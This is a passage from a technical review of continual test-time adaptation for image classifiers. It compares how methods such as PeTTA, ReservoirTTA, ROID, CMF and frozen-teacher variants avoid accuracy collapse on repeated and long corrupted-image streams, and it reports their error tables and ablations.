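*The Entropy Enigma* also rejects an older explanation, based on a toy data set, that entropy minimization fails because the logits grow. It argues that this doesn't apply to most test-time adaptation, where the last layer stays fixed. However, the last layer is also fixed in the two-dimensional model, and the logits still grow there because the normalization scales multiply the inputs to that layer. ResNet-50 provides better evidence against the older explanation, since its weights grew visibly only after accuracy had collapsed.

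### Losses that limit confidence

Other researchers have changed the loss to discourage runaway confidence. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, ran Tent on pictures with severe snow and saw accuracy rise briefly and then collapse, even when they filtered out the most uncertain pictures. Their loss reserves part of each prediction for "don't know". For K classes with logits zₖ, this part is u = K/Σₖ exp(zₖ), so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.27. COME minimizes the entropy over the classes and u together, so the model can also lower its loss by confidently answering "don't know". To keep u close to the source model's value, it blocks the part of the gradient that would increase the norm of the logit vector. Its largest reported accuracy gain across short, lifelong and open-world tests is 34.5%, which is a poor guide to typical performance on a long stream. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in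 *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, hide increasing amounts of the main object in each picture and train the model to give the more hidden versions the same predictions as the less hidden ones. A second term lowers the entropy of a clearer version only until it is below that of a more hidden one by a set margin. With a vision transformer on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, average error was 39.2%, compared with 51.0% for Tent and 55.8% for the source model. That was a single pass through the corruptions, and ETA also looked stable in a single pass before it collapsed on CCC.

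## Streams that return to earlier conditions: PeTTA and ReservoirTTA (2023–2025)

A surveillance camera films the same cycle of daylight and darkness every day. If its model makes more mistakes tonight than it made on similar images a month ago, the updates in between have probably harmed it. Hoang and colleagues based a test on this idea and designed PeTTA, a method that updates the model more cautiously as it drifts. A later method, ReservoirTTA, keeps separate weights for each condition and reuses them when the condition returns.

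### The same conditions, 20 times

Hoang and colleagues run the model through the same sequence of conditions 20 times without resetting it. On the corruption datasets, each visit covers the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, always in the same order, with 150,000 images on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C and 75,000 on ImageNet-C. Images of the same class arrive in runs, as in RoTTA's original tests. Every visit uses the same images and corruptions, so the source model's error stays constant, and a lasting rise in the adapted model's error must come from its updates.

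On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA's error was 24.6% on the first visit, compared with the source model's 43.5%. It then rose on every visit, passing the source model's on the seventh and reaching 70.3% on the twentieth. On ImageNet-C, RoTTA's error fell from 68.3% to 61.8% on the third visit but had risen to 95.1% by the eighth. Shuffling the order of the corruptions before each visit produced the same pattern.

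The confusion matrices, which count how often the model assigns each label to images of each class, show the class collapse on CIFAR-10-C, in which the model labeled most animals "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". With ten equally common classes, a model that used only those two labels would have an error of at least 80%. RoTTA's error was 70.3%, so it must still have recognized some images from the other classes.

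A method's error rate on the first visit poorly predicted its error rate on the last. The table gives error rates in per cent on ImageNet-C, where the source model's error is 82.0%. TRIBE is a 2024 method that trains three linked networks.

| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 60.4 | 79.1 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| ROID | 62.7 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| TRIBE | 63.6 | 69.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
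| PeTTA | 65.3 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| RoTTA | 68.3 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |

After one visit, EATA ranked first and PeTTA fourth. After 20 visits, only PeTTA and ROID still beat the source model. However, a method can have a flat error curve and still perform badly. On CIFAR-10-C, ROID's error was 72.7% on both the first and last visits, far above the source model's. Consecutive samples from the same class degraded its predictions from the start, with no sign that errors built up further.

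### How PeTTA measures drift

PeTTA keeps RoTTA's averaged teacher, normalization layer and class-balanced memory of 64 images. It also measures how far the model has moved from the source model and uses the result to control later updates.

For each class y, PeTTA stores a running mean μ̂ of the features of images that it labels y. At each step, the running mean moves 5% of the way towards the average for the new images with that label. PeTTA compares it with the mean μ₀ and variances from the source data:

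γ = 1 − exp(−D), where D = Σⱼ (μ̂ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)²/σ₀ⱼ²

D is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each feature's shift relative to its normal spread. A shift of 0.5 in a feature with variance 1 counts as much as a shift of 1 in a feature with variance 4. The two shifts together give D = 0.5 and γ = 0.39.

Hoang and colleagues took the idea from their Gaussian theory, in which the mean of one class drifts towards another. If the model starts labelling dogs as "deer", the running mean for "deer" moves towards the dogs and the γ for that class rises. PeTTA averages γ over the classes it predicts in the current batch, so a class that has vanished from the predictions drops out of the average, and PeTTA can detect its loss only through the γ of the class that absorbed it.

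The average γ sets two quantities:

λ = γλ₀ and α = (1 − γ)α₀

The first is the strength of a penalty on moving the student's weights away from their source values. The second is the share of the student's weights that enters the teacher at each step. With the usual settings of λ₀ = 10 and α₀ = 0.001, they change as follows:

| Squared distance D | γ | Penalty strength λ | Teacher's update rate α |
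|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00100 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.00090 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 3.9 | 0.00061 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 8.6 | 0.00014 |

In the last row, the teacher's weights move toward the student's at about a seventh of their normal rate. PeTTA never resets the weights, so it can keep what it has learned while these updates slow down.

A new condition can raise γ even when the model hasn't deteriorated. For example, a foggy picture can have unusual features in the unadapted source model. PeTTA may therefore slow its learning just when it needs to adapt. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes longer to adapt at first, which they attribute to its tighter constraints.

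### The anchor loss

PeTTA also trains the student to stay close to the source model's predictions. For source probabilities p₀ and student probabilities p, the anchor loss is

L = −Σₖ p₀ₖ log pₖ

This loss is the cross-entropy with the source model's prediction as the target, and PeTTA adds it to the loss that pulls the student towards the teacher. If both losses are plain cross-entropy and the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 while the source model gives it 0.4, the combined loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.6.

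The anchor loss acts directly on the predictions, unlike the weight penalty. But it also pulls the student towards the source model's mistakes, and the source model misclassifies about 82% of the images in ImageNet-C.

### PeTTA's results over 20 and 40 visits

Hoang and colleagues also took a model trained on photographs from the 126-class version of the DomainNet collection and tested it on clip art, paintings and sketches. The table shows error rates in per cent.

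| Dataset | Source | PeTTA, visit 1 | PeTTA, visit 2 | PeTTA, visit 5 | PeTTA, visit 20 | RoTTA, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.5 | 24.3 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.5 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| DomainNet | 45.3 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.9 | 85.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 65.3 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 99.6 |

PeTTA improved during the first few visits on every dataset and then changed little. Its gain over the source model was large on the corruption datasets but only 2.4 points on DomainNet by the last visit. TRIBE did better on CIFAR-10-C, with an average error of 17.5% over the 20 visits against PeTTA's 22.8%. When Hoang and colleagues extended that test to 40 visits, TRIBE showed signs of collapse and PeTTA stayed stable.

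Over 40 visits, PeTTA's average error was 22.9% on CIFAR-10-C, 35.1% on CIFAR-100-C and 61.0% on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C average over the first 20 visits was 60.5%, which implies about 61.5% for the second 20. That rise of about one point is roughly twice the standard deviation between runs, so it may reflect slow drift. The 40 visits cover 3 million ImageNet-C images, fewer than half as many as one CCC stream contains. Hoang and colleagues don't claim that their constraints rule out error accumulation.

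### Which parts of PeTTA matter?

The ablations show how much each part contributes. These are average error rates over 20 visits, in per cent:

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or anchor loss | 42.6 | 63.0 | 77.9 | 93.4 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = λ₀ | 42.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Anchor loss only | 25.4 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Adaptive penalty only | 27.1 | 55.0 | 59.7 | 92.7 |
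| Adaptive penalty and teacher rate | 23.9 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 75.7 |
| Adaptive penalty and anchor loss | 26.2 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 62.0 |
| All parts | 22.8 | 35.1 | 42.9 | 60.5 |

Most of the improvement on ImageNet-C came from the anchor loss, and the adaptive penalty alone barely helped. With both in place, adjusting the teacher's rate lowered the error by another 0.3 to 3.4 points. The table has no version with the anchor loss and a fixed penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the last two rows' success depends on measuring drift.

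Being too weak can't explain why the fixed penalty failed. Because γ never exceeds 1, the adaptive penalty is never stronger than the fixed one at λ₀, yet it cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 42.0% to 27.1%. This result is puzzling given Hoang and colleagues' argument that a constant penalty can't prevent collapse because the drift speeds up as errors increase.

In every ablation that collapsed, γ rose quickly and then levelled off near its maximum, after which the penalty could not respond to further drift. Large networks may reach this point easily. For ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, the formula gives a γ of 0.99 when each feature shifts by only 0.05 standard deviations.

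PeTTA was not very sensitive to λ₀. Values from 1 to 100 gave average errors between 60.5% and 62.4% on ImageNet-C. The measure of distance between weights mattered more on this benchmark, where replacing cosine similarity with squared distance raised the average error from 60.5% to 70.8%. The other averages changed by no more than half a point.

### The source statistics PeTTA needs

PeTTA needs a mean and a set of variances for each class, which the trained model doesn't include. The developer could calculate them from the training set and deliver them with the model. An operator with unlabelled images from the original conditions could instead estimate them by running the source model on those images and using its predictions as labels.

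Hoang and colleagues used the second approach with clean test or validation images. With a quarter of the available images, about 12 per class, PeTTA's average error on ImageNet-C was 61.4%, compared with 60.5% with all 50,000, so the method doesn't need a large sample. But for the corruption datasets, the clean images are the same photographs that later appear in the stream with corruptions added. In deployment, the statistics would come from different images and might fit less well.

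### ReservoirTTA: separate weights for each condition

PeTTA uses a single set of weights for all conditions. In *ReservoirTTA*, Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves even a well-anchored model open to interference. They define a stability region around the best weights for each condition, and assume that a model collapses if it starts adapting from outside that region. Under this assumption, if the best weights for fog lie outside the region for night, a model that has reached them will collapse when it starts adapting to night.

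Their theorem on collapse assumes that the weights approach the best values on average, and it bounds the chance that random variation carries them too far. It therefore does not cover cases where wrong pseudo-labels pull the average itself in the wrong direction.

ReservoirTTA is an addition to existing methods such as Tent or EATA. It keeps up to 16 sets of trained weights and processes each batch in four steps:

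1. **Measure the style.** A separate, fixed network, VGG-19, processes the batch. For each channel in three of its early layers, ReservoirTTA takes the logarithm of the variance across the batch. These numbers describe properties such as contrast and texture.
2. **Find the condition.** It compares the style with the centres of the clusters found so far. If the nearest centre is farther away than a threshold and there is room for another model, it starts a new cluster.
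3. **Update one model.** Only the model for the nearest cluster takes a gradient step.
4. **Predict.** ReservoirTTA averages the weights of all the models, giving more weight to those with closer styles, and uses the resulting network to predict the labels.

For the surveillance camera, daytime updates would leave the night model unchanged, so it could resume at dusk from where it stopped at dawn. This limits forgetting between visits and stops one condition's updates from interfering with another's. The grouping doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so a collapsing model's wrong labels can't put pictures in the wrong cluster.

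ReservoirTTA also updates the cluster centres during the stream. To keep recent conditions from dominating them, it stores 1,024 style measurements sampled evenly from the stream so far. It adjusts the centres so that each stored style belongs clearly to one cluster and all clusters remain in use.

### Better on return, but not on arrival

Vray and colleagues also used 20 visits, but shuffled the classes. The table gives error rates in per cent, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

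| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | CIFAR-10-C, visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | ImageNet-C, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 17.8 | 30.9 | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| ETA with ReservoirTTA | 17.5 | 16.4 | 59.8 | 53.1 |
| EATA | 17.5 | 17.8 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
| EATA with ReservoirTTA | 17.5 | 16.4 | 58.0 | 51.0 |
| PeTTA | 23.0 | 17.2 | 67.5 | 60.1 |

ReservoirTTA made almost no difference on the first visit, when it had no earlier weights to reuse. By the last visit, it had lowered EATA's error on ImageNet-C by 4.9 points. This timing is good evidence that the gain comes from returning to stored weights. PeTTA remained stable here too, but its cautious adaptation increased error when classes were shuffled, and on ImageNet-C its error stayed above plain EATA's throughout.

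Separate models also take longer to degrade because each makes fewer updates. When each of the 15 corruptions has its own model, that model trains on one corruption per visit, while a shared model trains on all 15. After 20 visits, a specialized model has made only as many updates as a shared model makes in one and a third visits. This doesn't fully explain ReservoirTTA's lower error, because after a similar number of updates, Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was 23.6% without ReservoirTTA (on the second visit) and 17.6% with it (on the twentieth). Twenty visits are too few to show that each specialized model would stay accurate over a long deployment.

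Keeping conditions apart doesn't correct confirmation bias within one condition, and some methods still got worse with ReservoirTTA. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error with ReservoirTTA rose from 38.1% to 44.0%. On ten rounds of street scenes, ReservoirTTA slowed Tent's decline, but by the tenth round Tent scored below the source model in all four conditions. In snow, for example, Tent scored 54.7 with ReservoirTTA and 52.0 without it, while the source model scored 57.8.

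On CCC, where conditions change gradually, ReservoirTTA lowered EATA's average error from 60.3% to 58.8% with ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, ETA's error was higher with ReservoirTTA than without it over the first 6,700 steps (44.1% versus 42.7%) but lower over roughly the last 40,000 (38.5% versus 40.8%). In that setting, EATA with a single model did best with a penalty strength of 2,000, while EATA with 16 models did best with no penalty. Vray and colleagues attribute this difference to the steadier conditions each of the 16 models adapts to, though each model also receives fewer updates.

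### When a condition is new

When a new condition appears, ReservoirTTA creates a model for it by copying an existing one. It chooses the model whose predictions on the new batch are confident but spread over many classes. Copying an adapted model worked better than starting from the source weights on a vision transformer, but worse for Tent and ETA on convolutional networks, probably because their stored models had already drifted.

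ReservoirTTA sets its threshold for a new condition using the styles of 2,000 source images, so, like PeTTA, it needs more than the trained model. In the CIFAR-100-C tests, it settled on about 15 clusters, which matches the number of corruptions. CoLA, another method that separates conditions, reached 160. Once ReservoirTTA has 16 models, it must use them to handle any further conditions. That limit suits a benchmark with 15 corruptions, but an operator wouldn't know how many conditions to expect.

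The models need little extra memory because they share all the weights that adaptation doesn't change. For a vision transformer, 16 sets of normalization weights amount to 0.7% of the network. Vray and colleagues put the extra computation at up to 30%, but their transformer results show ETA's running time rising from twice the source model's to three times, a 50% increase.

ReservoirTTA works less well with small batches because they make its style measurements noisy. Runs of images from one class can also distort these measurements, because the measured style then partly reflects the images' content. Vray and colleagues handled such runs by borrowing RoTTA's balanced memory, but giving each model its own memory would take a lot of computing resources.

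### What each kind of stream can detect

When a stream returns to earlier conditions, a change in error between visits reflects the model's past updates rather than the difficulty of the images. CCC separates these two effects approximately by calibrating its difficulty. A recurring stream needs no calibration because each visit can be compared with the one before.

The average error for a visit can still mask high error just after a condition returns. In Vray and colleagues' tests, EATA's error on snow was stable overall across 20 visits, but it jumped each time snow returned and then fell as the model readjusted. For a camera at dusk, those first batches might matter more than the average for the night.

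In a recurring test, the model also encounters nothing new after the first visit. The same photographs return, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to those particular pictures. CCC also reuses its photographs but keeps applying new mixtures of corruptions to them, which makes it a better test of unfamiliar conditions.

Whether a method appears to fail can depend on the details of the recurring stream. RoTTA collapsed on CIFAR-10-C when the classes came in runs, but when they were shuffled, its error fell slightly over 20 visits, from 19.4% to 18.4%. These results come from two studies that also used different batch sizes, so class order may not be the only reason for the difference. On ImageNet-C, RoTTA collapsed even with shuffled classes.

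A method can also pass the recurring test and fail on CCC. ETA's error on ImageNet-C was slightly lower on the 20th visit than on the first, but in Press and colleagues' experiments, also with ResNet-50, its accuracy fell almost to chance on CCC-Medium.

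## Keeping the source weights in every update: weight mixing and the frozen teacher (2024–2026)

A full reset discards everything the model has learned, which lowers accuracy when the model was doing well. A gentler option is to move the weights slightly back toward their source values after every update. ROID does this, and a later method, CMF, also lets the values the weights are pulled toward change. Another option is to let the student change freely but keep the source weights in the teacher, so the student's mistakes never reach the teacher that supplies its targets.

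### One per cent of the way back

In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) introduced ROID after measuring how adapting to one condition affects accuracy under others. They ran Tent on 40,000 ImageNet images with a single corruption, then tested the model on the other 10,000 images under every corruption and without any. A learning rate of 0.001 gave better accuracy than 0.0001 on the corruption used for adaptation and similar ones, but worse accuracy on the rest and on clean images. Training on the true labels also reduced accuracy on some other corruptions, so better pseudo-labels would not remove the problem.

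ROID trains only the normalization weights. After each gradient step, which changes the weights by u, it mixes in some of the source weights:

θ ← m(θ + u) + (1 − m)θ₀

Marsden and colleagues fix m at 0.99, so after each update every weight moves 1% of the way back to its source value. If the gradient pushes a weight by the same amount u at every step, its distance d from the source value levels off at m·u/(1 − m), the solution of d = m(d + u). Here that limit is 99u, and the weight gets halfway there in 69 steps. If the gradient stops pushing the weight, the distance halves every 69 steps.

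CoTTA's random restoration has the same expected limit when it restores 1% of the weights per step, but it resets those weights fully to their source values, while ROID moves every weight slightly toward its source value.

A model might already perform badly at a distance of 99u, so Marsden and colleagues had to find a good value of m by experiment. The table gives their percentage error rates on the sequence of 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, for a version of ROID without two of its other parts.

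| m | Limit on drift | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9u | 63.0 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| 0.95 | 19u | 60.0 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| 0.99 | 99u | 56.1 | 49.7 | 47.0 |
| 0.995 | 199u | 56.3 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| 0.999 | 999u | 58.4 | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| 0.99975 | 3,999u | 60.1 | 53.4 | 47.9 |

A very tight limit prevents useful adaptation. Loosening the limit from 99u to 3,999u raised the error by 0.9 to 4.0 points in a single pass through the corruptions. The increase would probably be larger on a longer stream, because the weights would have more time to drift.

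### How much the mixing contributes

ROID also changes the loss. It uses SLR, which keeps training on confident predictions, but ROID stops the gradient once a probability passes 0.99 so that the logits cannot grow without limit. It gives more weight to predictions that are confident and unlike the model's recent ones, and skips those that are less unusual than the batch average. A consistency term rewards similar predictions for an image and an altered copy of it. ROID also applies "prior correction", which multiplies each prediction by a smoothed estimate of how common the class is in the current batch. This changes the output but not the training.

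Marsden and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The figures are error rates in per cent, averaged over several data sets and networks.

| Version | Conditions in sequence | Conditions mixed | In sequence, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 61.7 | 57.7 | 54.6 |
| SLR loss | 52.6 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| With loss weighting | 46.1 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| With weight mixing | 45.0 | 46.9 | 46.7 |
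| With consistency term | 43.9 | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| With prior correction | 43.9 | 45.9 | 26.8 |

When the classes were shuffled, most of the improvement came from the loss weighting, and mixing in the source weights lowered the error by only 1.1 points. When the images were sorted by class, mixing lowered the error by 13.7 points, bringing it back below the source model's. Mixing therefore helps most when the training signal is bad, which fits its role of limiting damage. It slightly raised the error on mixed conditions, where each batch is varied enough that the model has no single condition to overfit.

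A separate experiment supports the idea that varied predictions matter. Marsden and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-100-C. It stayed stable under most corruptions when they repeated a single corruption many times, but its predictions became steadily more biased towards a few classes when they alternated the 15 corruptions. With ROID's loss weighting, Tent stayed stable in nearly every case, even without mixing in the source weights.

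A test of forgetting alternated 50,000 corrupted images with 50,000 clean ones. CoTTA's error on the clean images rose after each corruption, EATA's rose only a little, and ROID's was close to the source model's every time. Unlike EATA, ROID needs no images from the original conditions, only a copy of the source normalization weights.

Other groups have since tested ROID for longer. Hoang and colleagues found that its error on ImageNet-C did not rise over 20 visits, as expected with a fixed limit on drift. But Lim and colleagues raised its accuracy on the hard CCC streams by adding resets, so drift within the limit can be harmful when the images are hard enough.

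### CMF: letting the anchor move

A fixed anchor keeps pulling the model back even when the model has learned something useful. *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee and Chang, 2024) replaces it with an anchor that slowly follows the adapted model. The idea comes from the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object, such as a ship, from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the ship's position, then moves that estimate towards the new measurement. The more uncertain the prediction is compared with the measurement, the further the estimate moves.

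In CMF the anchor μ plays the part of the ship, and the weights θ after a gradient step are the noisy measurement. Both start at θ₀. After each gradient step, CMF makes four calculations:

1. It predicts the anchor by moving it 1% of the way to the source weights, μ ← 0.99μ + 0.01θ₀, and raises its uncertainty, Σ ← 0.99²Σ + q.
2. It computes the share k = Σ/(Σ + r), where r is the assumed noise in the adapted weights.
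3. It moves the anchor towards the adapted weights, μ ← (1 − k)μ + kθ, and lowers the uncertainty, Σ ← (1 − k)Σ.
4. It mixes the anchor into the model, θ ← 0.99θ + 0.01μ.

Lee and Chang set q to 0.005 and r to 0.995. The uncertainty starts at zero, so k is 0.5% at the first step and climbs to about 6%. To save computation, they use one number for the uncertainty of all the weights, and the formulas for Σ and k don't depend on the data. CMF therefore follows the same schedule however noisy the updates are, so it only loosely resembles a Kalman filter.

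When q = 0, the anchor stays at θ₀ and CMF becomes ROID's weight mixing. With the usual settings and a constant push u, the CMF model's distance from the source weights levels off at about 740u, compared with 99u for ROID. Without the small pull towards θ₀ in the first calculation, the anchor would follow the model anywhere and this distance would have no limit.

Lee and Chang compared the fixed and moving anchors, keeping the rest of the method unchanged. The figures are error rates in per cent, averaged over ImageNet-C and a set of clip art, paintings and other styles, with the conditions both in sequence and mixed. Data2vec is a transformer pre-trained in a different way.

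| Network | Entropy loss, fixed | Entropy loss, moving | ROID's loss, fixed | ROID's loss, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 56.0 | 57.8 | 46.9 | 45.4 |
| Swin transformer | 57.9 | 58.1 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Data2vec | 50.4 | 51.0 | 45.4 | 43.6 |

The moving anchor improved results with ROID's loss but worsened them with plain entropy minimization. An anchor that follows the adapted weights also picks up their errors, so it depends on a loss that keeps the predictions varied. The gains over ROID itself were smallest on the standard sequence of 15 corruptions, where the vision transformer's error fell from 45.0% to 44.8%. The tests were single passes, too short to show whether a limit of 740u is safe over millions of images.

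CMF also worked on speech. On recorded talks, the source model got 12.2% of words wrong. SUTA, an earlier adaptation method for speech, had an error rate of 67.7% when it carried its updates from one utterance to the next and 12.0% when it reset after each. CMF carried its updates over and had an error rate of 11.8%. For speech, Lee and Chang moved the model a fifth of the way to the anchor at each step, a much tighter constraint than they used for images. The small gain over resetting suggests that one utterance had little to teach the model that would help with the next.

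### How an averaged teacher loses the source model

CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL all rely on an averaged teacher for stability. Its update looks much like ROID's, but it mixes in the student's weights where ROID mixes in the source weights. Sójka and colleagues unrolled the teacher's update to show where this leads. After n steps,

θ_teacher = βⁿθ₀ + (1 − β)(θₙ + βθₙ₋₁ + β²θₙ₋₂ + … + βⁿ⁻¹θ₁)

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the student's weights after each step, and the most recent count most. The source weights keep only a share of βⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In ROID, by contrast, the source weights always count in full and old updates fade.

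If the student drifts steadily by g per step, the moving-average teacher eventually trails it by βg/(1 − β), which is 999g for β = 0.999 and 9,999g for β = 0.9999. A larger β delays the teacher's drift, but the teacher still ends up moving as fast as the student, with no limit on how far it goes.

How fast the source share disappears depends on the length of the stream. If one round of ImageNet-C has 75,000 images, as in Hoang and colleagues' test, it takes about 1,170 updates with batches of 64:

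| Rounds | Source share, β = 0.999 | Source share, β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 89% |
| 3 | 3% | 70% |
| 20 | practically none | 9.6% |
| 100 | practically none | 0.0008% |

The failures that Sójka and colleagues observed fit this timing fairly well. With β = 0.999 and no other safeguards, accuracy began to fall after two or three rounds. With β = 0.9999, CoTTA beat a teacher that never changes over 20 rounds but fell well below it when they extended the test to 100. (Their text says that the longer test used ImageNet-C, while its caption says CIFAR-10-C. A round of CIFAR-10-C has twice as many images, so the source share would have vanished even sooner.)

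Losing the source weights' share of the teacher removes a safeguard, but it doesn't cause collapse by itself. With β = 0.999, CoTTA averaged 52.8% over 20 rounds of ImageNet-C, although its teacher kept practically none of the starting weights. CoTTA scored 53.5% with random restoration switched off, so restoration doesn't explain this result. A teacher averaged from good student weights can still be a good teacher, but nothing corrects it once the student goes wrong.

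### Freezing the teacher

Sójka and colleagues propose setting β to 1, so that the teacher keeps the source weights permanently. They call it an "intransigent teacher". The student still learns by gradient descent, and it now makes the predictions because a frozen teacher's output wouldn't benefit from the training. The teacher recomputes its normalization statistics however the original method did, so its predictions can still adjust to fog or noise.

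The teacher and the student start out identical, so if both processed the same image, they would agree and the student would learn nothing. The training signal comes from altering the images. In CoTTA's consistency loss, for example, the teacher classifies an altered copy and the student is trained to give the same answer for the original. The frozen teacher's targets are often wrong, but they don't get worse as the student changes, which breaks the feedback loop that makes errors accumulate.

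They first tested this with a single loss and no other safeguards. The loss was either CoTTA's consistency loss or the contrastive loss from AdaContrast (2022), which pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same picture and pushes apart the features of different pictures. The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent with ResNet-50.

| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, 1 round | ImageNet-C, 20 rounds | CCC-Medium |
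|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

A test of only one round would have shown almost no difference between the teachers. On CCC, accuracy was 27.2% with a frozen teacher but collapsed to 1.6% without one. Recomputing the normalization statistics without any training gave 27.3% on the same stream and 31.4% on the 20 rounds, so the consistency loss with a frozen teacher avoided collapse but did not improve on the statistics alone. The contrastive loss beat the statistics alone by about 5 points on both long streams.

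### Four complete methods

Sójka and colleagues then froze the teachers in AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL without retuning anything. Each pair below gives the accuracy in per cent with batches of 64, first with the averaged teacher and then with the frozen one.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 rounds | ImageNet-C, 20 rounds | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Recomputed statistics | 79.1 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
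| AdaContrast | 81.8 → 85.4 | 18.8 → 40.4 | 2.4 → 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 → 68.3 | 52.8 → 35.4 | 8.3 → 26.3 |
| RoTTA | 82.3 → 79.7 | 13.2 → 32.9 | 1.1 → 21.7 |
| PETAL | 56.3 → 78.8 | 36.8 → 32.3 | 13.1 → 16.3 |

The experiments also included two data sets of drawings, paintings and other styles, and everything was repeated with batches of ten, giving 40 pairs in all. With averaged teachers, 21 results were at least one point below the source model, compared with only three with frozen teachers, all three from batches of ten. AdaContrast gained the most on average with batches of 64 (12.2 points), and CoTTA with batches of ten (25.2 points).

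Sójka and colleagues say these results challenge the 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues, which they read as suggesting that teacher–student training inherently prevents collapse. The 21 failures show that averaged teachers don't guarantee this. In its comparison with ordinary continual learning, the survey names the fixed source model as the anchor for stability, and a frozen teacher fits that description much better than an averaged one.

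The CCC results are less encouraging than the count of collapses, because all four methods with frozen teachers scored lower there than recomputed statistics did. Sójka and colleagues switched off gradient training to check how much of the benefit comes from the statistics. The full method did at least as well as this version in 26 of 32 cases, but the check left out CCC, the longest stream.

Their results on other networks show that the frozen teacher does help without batch normalization. On 20 rounds of ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, AdaContrast scored 33.9% with its averaged teacher and 43.5% with a frozen one, compared with 39.8% for the source model. Both versions used the learning rate that worked best for the averaged teacher in short tests. In a simulated driving test that repeatedly went from day to night, CoTTA scored 50.9 for labelling each pixel with an averaged teacher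 and 60.8 with a frozen one, compared with 58.4 for the source model.

### Counting what the model used to know

To look for accumulated damage, Sójka and colleagues count negative flips, the pictures that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide these losses:

adapted accuracy = source accuracy − negative flips + positive flips

Suppose the source model classifies 180 of 1,000 images correctly. If the adapted model gets 30 of those wrong but 200 others right, accuracy rises from 18% to 35%, while the negative flip rate, the share of all images that went from right to wrong, is 3%. If that rate keeps rising when the same images return, the model is still losing abilities it had before adaptation.

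The average rate stayed flat on every data set with frozen teachers, but rose in most experiments with averaged teachers. CoTTA's rate also rose with every repetition in the tests where it had the highest accuracy, so Sójka and colleagues expect it to collapse eventually. It had not yet collapsed after 20 rounds, when its average accuracy was still far above the source model's.

They also tracked the effective rank of the student's features on 150 pictures they had kept, which, unlike counting negative flips, requires no labels. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary, so it falls if the features of all the pictures become alike. It dropped sharply, for example by half, in four of the six collapses with batches of 64 outside CCC, and fell slightly in the other two. An operator could monitor it, though a slight fall would be hard to tell from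 harmless variation.

### Learning rates

The frozen teacher limits errors in the targets but does not constrain the student's weights, so a large enough learning rate can still ruin the student's accuracy. The table shows accuracy (%) over 20 rounds of ImageNet-C, again with the averaged teacher first.

| Method | Usual rate | 10 times higher | 50 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 18.8 → 40.4 | 19.6 → 36.3 | 12.4 → 32.7 |
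| CoTTA | 52.8 → 35.4 | 4.1 → 25.7 | 0.1 → 17.3 |
| RoTTA | 13.2 → 32.9 | 0.2 → 4.1 | 0.1 → 2.1 |

Freezing the teacher made AdaContrast and CoTTA much less sensitive, but RoTTA collapsed with or without a frozen teacher. CoTTA's best result was fragile, since a tenfold increase in the learning rate cut its accuracy from 52.8% to 4.1%.

Tuning the learning rate with labels removes much of the frozen teacher's advantage. When Sójka and colleagues chose the best rate separately for each of four repeated data sets, CoTTA averaged 59.5% with its usual teacher and 53.1% with a frozen one. When they chose the rate on ImageNet-C and used it everywhere, which is closer to the best an operator could do, CoTTA averaged 40.0% with its usual teacher and 46.0% with a frozen one.

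### The price of a teacher that never learns

The largest loss from freezing the teacher was on 20 rounds of ImageNet-C, where CoTTA lost 17.4 points of accuracy, from 52.8% to 35.4%. It also lost 11.0 points on one of the collections of drawings and paintings. Ordinary CoTTA had been the best method in both tests, and Sójka and colleagues conclude that the frozen teacher kept the student too close to the source model. The loss can be even clearer on short streams. On one round of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 82.2% with the averaged teacher and 68.6% with the frozen one.

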